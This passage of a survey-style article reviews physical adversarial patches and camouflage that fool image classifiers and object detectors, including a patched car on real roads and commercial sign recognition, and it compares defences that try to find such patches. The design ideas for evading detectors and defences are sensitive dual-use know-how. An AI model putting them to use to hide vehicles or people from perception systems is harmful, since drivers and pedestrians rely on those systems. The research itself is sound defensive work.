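Digital filters give some indirect evidence, because blurring a picture imitates part of the effect of distance. Cheng and colleagues tested five image changes against their attack on distance estimation, and only a median blur brought the error below 5 metres. The vehicle camouflage of Fang and colleagues lowered AP50 by roughly 70 points, and an edge-preserving smoothing filter restored only 6 to 11 of them. Their camouflage covers the whole vehicle, so it can use larger shapes than a small patch can.

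### Small tests with selected or perfect results

Duan and colleagues printed AdvCam patterns on A3 or A4 paper and photographed each scene 20 times with a phone, from various angles and distances. As in their digital tests, the classifier was a separately trained VGG-19. A wood texture made it predict a street sign in one scene, and a Pikachu logo on a jersey made it predict an Irish terrier in another. A third attack used three different styles of stain to make it classify a street sign as a barbershop.

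The AdvCam paper shows examples that worked but gives no physical success rates, so its test shows only that such attacks are possible. Even 20 successes in 20 photographs would be compatible with a true rate as low as about 86%. The comparison with PGD, which spreads small changes over the object, is more informative. On the jersey, PGD failed even when it could change each pixel by up to 128 steps out of 255, while AdvCam and a conspicuous patch both succeeded. In print, the large changes that a style loss permits mattered more than PGD's good score for naturalness on screen.

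Fang and colleagues used a projector instead of a printer. They projected 15 vehicle pictures onto 3D-printed models, photographed the models, generated camouflage from the photographs and projected it back. The detector missed the vehicle in all 15 cases. Projecting the original pictures had hardly changed its confidence, so projection alone does not explain the misses.

However, this test avoids most of the difficulties of print. The room was nearly dark, the models were matte and 18 centimetres long, and the phone stood close to the projector, so the camera and projector faced the models from almost the same angle. Projected light also isn't subject to the limits of ink. The detection thresholds were high, at 0.948 for aerial images and 0.806 for ordinary ones. Some camouflaged vehicles in the ordinary images still had confidence scores as high as about 0.7, which would count as a detection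 at a threshold of 0.5.

### A patched car on three routes

Cheng and colleagues tested their patch under more realistic conditions by filming a real car on three routes, with and without the patch. They filmed for about four minutes in each condition and analysed five frames per second. The lighting changed, and the cars turned as well as driving straight. As in their simulations, they then ran a 3D detector on the distances estimated from each frame to detect the car.

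| Route | Frames without and with patch | Car detected without patch | Car detected with patch | Mean distance error without patch | Mean distance error with patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 477 and 468 | 98.32% | 9.62% | 0.52 m | 6.73 m |
| 2 | 412 and 408 | 85.92% | 2.70% | 0.77 m | 8.92 m |
| 3 | 402 and 402 | 86.57% | 2.49% | 0.62 m | 7.68 m |
| All | 1,291 and 1,278 | 90.70% | 5.16% | 0.64 m | 7.77 m |

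The patch removed 94% of the detections on the road (1 − 5.16/90.70). In simulated scenes, the smallest patch had hidden the car in 93% to 98% of cases, so by this measure the attack lost almost nothing when printed and used on a real road. But a success rate this close to 100% can mask a loss in strength. If a patch distorts the car's shape far more than needed to hide it, printing could halve the distortion without changing the detection rate much.

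The distance errors can't settle this because the car was always 7 metres away in simulation, whereas its distance varied on the road. The simulated patch, which covered a ninth of the car's rear, caused a mean error of up to 16.84 metres. In another simulation, the error shrank as the car moved farther away, but stayed above 3 metres out to 35 metres. Training with random transformations increased the attack's effect by about 41% in that simulation, which suggests that an attack trained without them would have been weaker on the road.

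The test also used only one patched car, and neighbouring video frames are very similar, so its 1,278 frames provide much less evidence than the same number of independent photographs. It did not include a comparison run with a harmless sticker of the same size. But in the earlier simulations, a patch almost identical to its style image caused an error of only 0.65 metres, so an ordinary sticker is unlikely to explain an error of nearly 8 metres.

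### When a natural-looking patch beat a conspicuous one

Zhou and colleagues directly compared natural and conspicuous patches as attacks on YOLOv2. They took 9,681 iPhone photographs, from 1 to 4 metres away, of volunteers holding the patches against their chests. The paper describes the patches as printed "using an iPad", but its colour loss refers to the iPad's display, so the patches may have been shown on a screen rather than printed.

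| Patch | Photographs | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless picture | 1,194 | 5.03% |
| GAN patch, first design | 1,646 | 8.32% |
| AdvTexture (conspicuous) | 1,211 | 12.72% |
| 2019 patch (conspicuous) | 1,319 | 13.57% |
| GAN patch, second design | 1,616 | 19.43% |
| MVPatch, first design | 1,438 | 22.60% |
| MVPatch, second design | 1,257 | 26.33% |

The two MVPatches had at least twice the effect of the 2019 patch after the harmless picture's 5.03% was subtracted. The 2019 patch was stronger in the digital tests, where it reduced YOLOv2's mAP to 4.69%, compared with 30% to 32% for the camouflaged MVPatches.

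Differences in how the patches were made could explain much of this reversal. Zhou and colleagues optimised MVPatch against five detectors at once, while the 2019 patch targeted only YOLOv2. A pattern that exploits peculiarities of one network may stop working when a camera slightly alters it. Misleading five networks probably requires more robust features. MVPatch's colours also suited the iPad's display, whereas the 2019 patch was designed for a printer. Size may also matter, since Thys and colleagues had used a board about 40 centimetres square, much larger than an iPad.

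The distance results fit the idea that the conspicuous 2019 patch depended more on fine detail than MVPatch did. At 1 metre, MVPatch had a success rate of 71.67% and the 2019 patch 63.46%. Over all the photographs, MVPatch's success rate was about a third of its 1-metre rate, and the 2019 patch's was about a fifth. These overall rates mix distances with angles, though, and a patch with more close-up photographs would have an advantage.

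A natural look did not guarantee a strong physical attack. One GAN patch did worse than both conspicuous patches and the other did better than both, so the specific design mattered more than whether the patch looked natural. Zhou and colleagues made an uncamouflaged MVPatch for their digital tests but left it out of the physical ones, so it is unclear whether camouflage helped, hurt or made no difference once the patch was printed and photographed.

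In the angle test, the volunteer turned by up to 90° while the patch turned the opposite way so that it always faced the camera. MVPatch's success rate fell from 39.5% at 0° as the angle increased, but this drop reflects the changing view of the person, not a slanted view of the patch.

Patches do not always get weaker with distance. The GAN patch and AdvTexture worked best at 2 metres. Yan and colleagues, whose printed patch was 24 centimetres square, found stronger effects at 1 to 1.5 metres than at 0.5 metres. However, they ran only 20 trials for each combination of distance and angle, so each success rate could easily be off by 10 percentage points or more. Even 1.5 metres is very close for a surveillance camera. They also acknowledge that their patch needs to look more natural, so their results provide little evidence about how much natural styling weakens an attack.

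### Detectors with a second, infrared camera

Adding an infrared sensor weakens patches designed for colour cameras. Zhu and colleagues tested several attacks on COMO, a detector that combines visible and infrared images. The table gives COMO's mAP50 on four datasets. CDUPatch is a conspicuous attack designed for both sensors.

| Patch | DroneVehicle | M3FD | LLVIP | VEDAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
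| None | 88.14% | 85.78% | 92.80% | 86.27% |
| Random patch | 85.30% | 84.71% | 90.51% | 74.27% |
| 2019 patch | 68.04% | 65.89% | 86.80% | 78.97% |
| GAN patch | 74.54% | 70.96% | 86.02% | 69.21% |
| AdvCam | 67.22% | 64.23% | 80.35% | 73.99% |
| CDUPatch | 42.53% | 60.59% | 82.24% | 64.22% |

AdvCam lowered the score by 12 to 22 points, and on VEDAI a random patch lowered it almost as much. The conspicuous 2019 patch was weaker than AdvCam on all four datasets, so styling does not seem to be the reason for AdvCam's limited effect. Zhu and colleagues explain that when a patch disrupts only the visible image, the infrared image still contains enough evidence to locate the object.

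The real protection may be greater than these figures suggest. Zhu and colleagues used CamoShift's adapter to give each colour-camera patch an infrared counterpart, but the adapter does not simulate the physics of heat. A thermal camera records heat, not colour, so a real printed patch might appear nearly blank in its images. CamoShift reduced mAP50 to between 22% and 33%, but it did so with the help of its simulated infrared shift.

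### Commercial traffic-sign systems

A car on the road differs from the models in these tests because outsiders usually can't inspect its network or the software that acts on the network's output. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported the first successful physical attack on a commercial classification system. Without access to the car's model, the researchers altered speed-limit signs in ways that people would find harder to notice, and consistently fooled the car's perception system in real driving.

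Success against one product does little to predict success against others. Researchers later tested published attacks on a range of commercial sign-recognition systems. Some attacks succeeded every time against particular functions of particular systems, but most did not carry over, and overall success was much lower than the researchers had expected from the academic results. Even a 2022 attack that had reportedly worked on a commercial system failed to generalise. A laboratory result on VGG-19 or YOLOv2 therefore shows a weakness in that model but is poor evidence about any particular car.

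One likely reason is that many commercial systems store the location of each sign they detect. Missing the sign in later frames then makes no difference, so an attack has to hide it in every frame. Suppose a patch hides a sign in 95% of frames and the car records 20 frames as it approaches. If the frames were independent, the chance of hiding the sign throughout would be 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. Storing detections helps an attack that makes a false sign appear, because succeeding in 5% of frames would give it a 64% chance of registering at least once. Consecutive frames are not independent, so the real effects would be smaller.

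The safety implications of Cheng and colleagues' driving results could also depend on whether a system tracks vehicles over time. On route 1, the detector still found the patched car in 45 frames over 94 seconds, or about once every two seconds on average. A tracking system might need only occasional detections to keep following the car. But if the 45 detections came in a few clusters, the car could have gone undetected for much longer than two seconds at a stretch, and a detection rate doesn't show how the detections were spaced.

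## Can defences find a patch that people overlook?

Some defences handle natural-looking patches almost as well as conspicuous ones, but most restore less of the accuracy lost to natural-looking patches. Camouflage still isn't always worthwhile for an attacker, because natural-looking patches usually do less damage in the first place. The natural patches in the tests below are mostly pictures of dogs generated by GANs or diffusion models, so the results are only indirect evidence about patches that look like rust or mud.

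### Ordinary to people, unusual to software

People judge a patch by what it seems to be and whether it belongs where it is. Defence software usually checks whether pixel statistics or network features look like those of ordinary photographs, and the two judgements can differ in either direction. One such statistic is entropy:

entropy = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of pixels with brightness i. A camouflage print with equal areas of three flat shades has an entropy of 1.58 bits, and random noise spread evenly over 256 brightness levels has 8. A close-up of real gravel may come nearer to the noise than to the print, although nobody would find it suspicious.

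Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, tested 11 defences on 94 patches. They also compared the patches with clean images using the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which is lower when two sets of images have similar network features. Among patches made to attack Faster R-CNN, the GAN and diffusion patches, which look natural to people, were farther from clean images (159 and 156) than the conspicuous 2019 patch (91). However, FID also responds to subject matter, such as the difference between a portrait of a dog and a street scene.

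### Searching for busy regions

Local gradients smoothing (LGS), a defence from 2019, divides the image into small overlapping blocks and measures how sharply brightness changes between neighbouring pixels. It then smooths the blocks with the largest changes. Jedi, from 2023, looks for regions with high entropy. An autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and reconstructs it, expands those regions into a complete patch outline, and Jedi fills the outlined area with surrounding colours.

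A smooth patch in a few flat colours should be hard for both methods to find, but a grainy rust patch might not be. Jedi helped less against natural patches in the tests that *DisPatch* reports. Averaged over three detectors, it raised mAP from 55.5% to 81.6% for the 2019 patch and from 76.6% to 81.4% for a GAN patch. With Jedi, the detectors were therefore about equally accurate against both patches.

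Both methods can also damage clean images, because foliage and patterned fabric are visually busy, like patches. In the benchmark by Zheng and colleagues, average AP on clean images fell from 92.7% to 86.6% with LGS and to 87.9% with Jedi.

### Detectors trained to recognise patches

Researchers can train a network on examples of patches instead of choosing a statistic in advance. SAC labels each pixel as patch or background and then completes the patch's shape. Ad-YOLO adds a "patch" class to an ordinary detector.

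Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *NAPGuard*, designed a detector specifically for natural-looking patches. They started with YOLOv5 and trained it to find a single class, "patch". For every training image x, they also made a sharpened copy, x − ∇²x, where the Laplacian ∇² measures how much each pixel differs from its neighbours. Sharpening makes the background busier, so the detector can't rely on the patch standing out by its fine detail. The training loss is

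total loss = 0.6 × detection loss on x + 0.4 × detection loss on the sharpened copy + 10 × feature difference

where the last term rewards similar internal features for the two versions. When NAPGuard processes a new image, it first blurs regions that it takes to contain mostly natural content. This step adds little. On a mixture of patches, the new training raised AP from 76.8% to 91.9%, and adding the blur raised it only to 92.2%.

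The table gives AP for detecting the patch itself, so higher scores are better for the defender. The plain detector is YOLOv5 trained on the same patches without the sharpened copies.

| Method | 2019 patch | GAN patches | Diffusion patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| LGS | 8.3% | 4.1% | 6.4% |
| SAC | 5.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Ad-YOLO | 47.7% | 34.0% | 40.5% |
| Plain detector | 87.8% | 68.0% | 54.5% |
| NAPGuard | 97.0% | 88.3% | 98.7% |

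The comparison puts SAC at a disadvantage because it kept its original training, while NAPGuard, Ad-YOLO and the plain detector were trained on Wu and colleagues' dataset. Finding a patch is also only a step towards finding the person carrying it. Zheng and colleagues removed the suspected patches and measured how well detectors then found people.

Their comparison includes three other kinds of defence. PAD, by Jing and colleagues (2024), uses a general segmentation model to find regions that differ from their surroundings in content and texture. NutNet, from *I Don't Know You, But I Can Catch You* (2024), uses an autoencoder that reconstructs only ordinary image blocks well, and masks the blocks it reconstructs badly. DIFFender uses a text-guided diffusion model to locate and repair patches. The clean scores are averages across all 11 detectors in the benchmark.

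| Defence | AP, 2019 patch | AP, GAN patch | AP, diffusion patch | AP, clean images | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.9% | 73.5% | 71.2% | 92.7% | – |
| SAC | 52.4% | 73.5% | 71.4% | 92.7% | 0.04 s |
| Ad-YOLO | 57.3% | 75.5% | 72.2% | 92.7% | 0.06 s |
| NAPGuard | 74.4% | 81.3% | 74.0% | 92.7% | 0.46 s |
| DIFFender | 51.6% | 67.5% | 72.1% | 86.6% | 12 s |
| PAD | 68.4% | 83.2% | 84.6% | 91.4% | about 30 s |
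| NutNet | 72.3% | 80.5% | 81.3% | 89.4% | 0.07 s |

NAPGuard restored 40.5 points against the 2019 patch, but only 7.8 against the GAN patch and 2.8 against the diffusion patch. Part of the reason is that the natural patches had left less to restore. If the clean score of 92.7% is the ceiling, NAPGuard recovered 69% of the lost accuracy for the 2019 patch, 40% for the GAN patch and 13% for the diffusion patch. PAD recovered 59%, 50% and 62%, so it had no consistent weakness against natural patches. (These shares are approximate, since the patch scores may come from a different selection of detectors.)

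An attacker would care more about the final scores. The table allows two comparisons between a natural patch and the 2019 patch for each of the six defences. In 11 of these 12, the defended detector was still more accurate against the natural patch. Camouflage made the patches harder to remove, but usually not by enough to make up for their weaker attack.

### Why trained detectors miss natural patches

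Wu and colleagues believe that natural patches escape defences because their fine detail resembles the surroundings. Zheng and colleagues found little difference in frequency content between natural and conspicuous patches, and instead attribute the escapes to the defences' unfamiliarity with natural patches. In their supplement, conspicuous patches made for Faster R-CNN have Fréchet inception distances (FIDs, where higher means less similar) of 57 to 75 from each other, while natural patches have FIDs of 149 to 173 from the conspicuous ones. A network trained mainly on conspicuous patches has therefore seen little that resembles a natural one.

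A conspicuous texture made for YOLOv2 also differed greatly from the other patches, and it too evaded NAPGuard and Ad-YOLO. This exception supports the explanation that a patch can escape a trained detector by being unfamiliar, whether or not it looks natural.

When Zheng and colleagues retrained NAPGuard on their larger dataset, its AP rose to 85–86% for the 2019, GAN and diffusion patches. However, they appear to have split the dataset by photograph, so NAPGuard had probably seen the same patches during training. It also improved by about 21 points on two kinds of patch left out of training, but both were conspicuous. The results show that a defender can learn to detect known camouflaged patches, but not how well this carries over to a new natural design.

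*The Unseen Adversaries* found a similar dependence on training examples. Classifiers that used VGG-16 features distinguished clean images from patched ones with 97% to 100% accuracy when the patch had appeared in training. Vision transformer features worked better for unseen patches.

### Rebuilding the image

A defence can learn what ordinary images look like instead of what patches look like. *DisPatch* does this with a diffusion model that fills in missing parts of a picture. It hides alternate squares of the image in a 32-by-32 chequerboard pattern, has the model repaint them, then repeats the process with the other squares hidden. Combining the two results gives a completely regenerated image.

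DisPatch then measures how much each pixel has changed and smooths these differences. The K-means algorithm sorts the pixels into two groups, and DisPatch replaces only the group that changed more. Since K-means always produces two groups, DisPatch replaces some pixels even in a clean image. This does little harm because the replacements look like plausible parts of the scene, whereas a black mask might hide something important.

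The table gives average mAP for YOLOv3, Faster R-CNN and DETR.

| Defence | Clean images | 2019 patch | GAN patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.9% | 55.5% | 76.6% |
| NutNet | 94.3% | 84.0% | 79.8% |
| PAD | 93.9% | 87.1% | 86.9% |
| DisPatch | 95.1% | 92.2% | 89.0% |

In this test, the GAN patch was much weaker than the 2019 patch without a defence, but it did slightly more damage once NutNet or DisPatch was in place. In Zheng and colleagues' benchmark, the 2019 patch did more damage than the GAN patch when NutNet was used. The two tests used different detectors and newly optimised patches, so neither ranking is reliable for NutNet in general.

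The slight improvement on clean images probably comes from the training data. The diffusion model and the detectors were all trained on COCO photographs, so regenerating a picture may make it more like the detectors' training images. The improvement might not carry over to a security camera with a very different view. DisPatch takes 0.32 seconds per image on an A100 graphics processor, which suits recorded footage better than driving.

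DisPatch also worked on a printed 2019 patch. Indoors, the patch hid a person from YOLOv3 in 99% of frames without a defence and in 20% with DisPatch. The test did not include a printed natural-looking patch.

### AntiStyler reverses style transfer

In 2026, Yankelev, Hofman and colleagues, in *AntiStyler*, turned the style loss into a defence. They observed that adversarial regions produce Gram matrices with larger entries than ordinary regions do, and that random noise does the same. Their method tries to remove the style of noise from an image by minimising

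α × content loss − β × style loss

where the style loss compares the output with a random-noise image. The minus sign reverses ordinary style transfer, so the optimiser moves the image away from the noise style while the content loss keeps objects in place. AntiStyler marks the pixels that change most. It then joins nearby marks, removes isolated ones, smooths the result and masks what remains.

The method needs no training on patches and is fast. Yankelev and colleagues found that Faster R-CNN took 93 milliseconds per image with the method, compared with 43 milliseconds on its own and 55 seconds with PAD. They also tested the method on pedestrian photographs with seven detectors. The table shows their average results, with four GAN patches in the last column.

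| | Clean images | 2019 patch | GAN patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 82.6% | 31.4% | 42.2% |
| AntiStyler | 81.6% | 59.9% | 49.4% |

AntiStyler restored 28.5 points against the 2019 patch and 7.1 against the natural ones. Without a defence, the GAN patches were on average weaker than the 2019 patch on six of the seven detectors, but with AntiStyler they were stronger on all seven. This is the clearest case here of a natural look giving the attacker an overall advantage.

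A patch optimised with a Gram-based style loss could be even harder for AntiStyler to find, because matching real rust or mud removes some of the difference that AntiStyler detects. The published tests don't include such a patch, but they include patches that blend into the background. AntiStyler raised mAP from 30.3% to 36.5% for these patches, and from 23.9% to 39.5% for square ones.

On clean images, the method sometimes masked vegetation and vivid fabrics, so it might also mask a patch styled as rust if the reference texture is rough enough. It would then probably mask real rust as well.

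### Adversarial training and CamoShift's test

Adversarial training changes the detector instead of the image. At each step, an attack searches for a patch that increases the detector's error, and training then reduces the error on the patched image:

minimise over detectors: average over images of (maximum over patches of detection loss)

Adversarial training depends on which patches the detector's training search can find. If the search produces only colourful noise, the detector learns little about patches styled as rust. *PBCAT* (2025) notes that researchers have studied adversarial training mostly for classifiers and small pixel changes, and that early work on detectors covered only patches. It combines several kinds of attack to protect against adversarial textures too. The extra computation happens during training, so the finished detector needs no additional processing time.

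Zhu and colleagues tested CamoShift against adversarial training, feature denoising (which filters the detector's internal signals) and input purification (which cleans the image before detection). They attacked YOLOv8 with a patch optimised on COMO, and used their stricter definition of success, which also covers the shifted position.

| Defence | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 78.4% |
| Adversarial training | 52.1% |
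| Feature denoising | 73.3% |
| Input purification | 74.5% |

Adversarial training prevented a third of the successful attacks, while denoising and purification prevented only 7% and 5%. We can learn little about camouflage from these results, because the simulated infrared shift also contributes to the attack's success. Even if purification removed every trace of the patch, the vehicle would still be in different places in the two images, and none of the three defences is designed to correct that mismatch. To measure the effect of the camouflage, Zhu and colleagues would have to repeat the test without the shift and compare the patch with a conspicuous one.

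### Masks that ignore appearance

Certified defences guarantee a correct answer for any patch up to a stated size, at least on images that pass a check, and they don't need to recognise the patch to do so. Xiang and colleagues published one such defence, PatchCleanser, for image classifiers in 2022. It neutralises a patch by masking pixels twice, according to *The Unseen Adversaries*.

PatchCleanser first classifies the image many times, each time with a mask in a different place. The positions ensure that at least one mask covers the whole patch, wherever it is. If all the answers agree, PatchCleanser returns that answer. Otherwise, it takes each masked image that got a minority answer and tries a second mask in every position. It accepts a minority answer only if the second mask never changes it, and otherwise returns the majority answer.

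If the patch causes a wrong minority answer, one of the second masks will cover the patch and the classifier will give the correct answer, so the disagreement rules out the wrong one. If the majority answer is wrong, the mask that covers the patch gives a correct minority answer, which stays the same under every second mask. This holds for any image that the classifier labels correctly under every possible pair of masks. It doesn't depend on the patch's colours or texture, so it applies equally to patches that look like rust and patches of random noise.

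The guarantee depends on the size of the patch. In an image 224 pixels wide, 36 masks of 64 by 64 pixels are enough to cover any patch up to 32 by 32, and each mask hides 8% of the image. For patches up to 96 by 96, each mask would have to hide at least 18%, and two masks together could hide 37%. The classifier would fail the check on more images because too little of the object would be visible.

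ObjectSeeker applies a similar idea to detectors by hiding the part of the image on one side or the other of many horizontal and vertical lines. Zheng and colleagues found that ObjectSeeker raised YOLOv3's AP from 32.2% to 69.2% on images with one conspicuous patch each. PAD and NutNet reached about 87% but offer no guarantee.

*DisPatch* tested ObjectSeeker with a patch on every person, which violates ObjectSeeker's assumption of a single patch. ObjectSeeker lowered Faster R-CNN's mAP from 51.0% to 18.4% with the 2019 patch, from 71.3% to 27.4% with the GAN patch, and from 96.3% to 88.6% on clean images. It also needs about 4 seconds per image, according to Yankelev and colleagues.

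### Attackers who know the defence

A defence can look strong only because the attacker has not prepared for it. Zheng and colleagues therefore gave attackers full knowledge of each defence, and many became much less effective. SAC was easy to bypass, and among the methods that detect or segment patches, only PAD was largely unaffected. DIFFender and Jedi also held up relatively well. Zheng and colleagues suggest that Jedi did so partly because attackers who lower a patch's entropy to evade it also weaken the patch.

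*DisPatch* reports the same conflict for informed versions of the 2019 patch and the GAN patch. The versions that were better at evading DisPatch were weaker attacks, and the defended detector did about as well as before or slightly better. But the optimisation had not converged after 5,000 steps, so a better attack may exist. Yankelev and colleagues also designed attacks with three levels of knowledge of AntiStyler, but all of them used a conspicuous patch.

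A camouflaged patch already has to look natural. Having to evade a defence as well favours the defender, unless the same features serve both purposes. For instance, a smooth texture could make a patch less noticeable to people and also help it evade a defence that detects sharp changes in brightness.

### Does a larger patch help the defender?

Enlarging a styled patch to make up for lost strength also makes it easier for a defence to find. Zheng and colleagues confirmed that defences located larger patches more accurately. However, the detectors then found fewer people, because a larger patch attacks more strongly and hides more of the person when a defence blacks it out.

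*DisPatch* enlarged the 2019 patch until its height was 30% of the diagonal of the person's bounding box. At that size, YOLOv3's mAP fell below 10% without a defence but stayed above 60% with DisPatch or NutNet. PAD became less effective as the patch grew.

This problem is most severe for whole-surface designs. If a camouflage pattern covers an entire car, a defence that removes the pattern also removes the car from the image. The defence could still raise an alarm, but the detector would have little left to recognise the car by. Adversarial training avoids this problem because it leaves the image intact.
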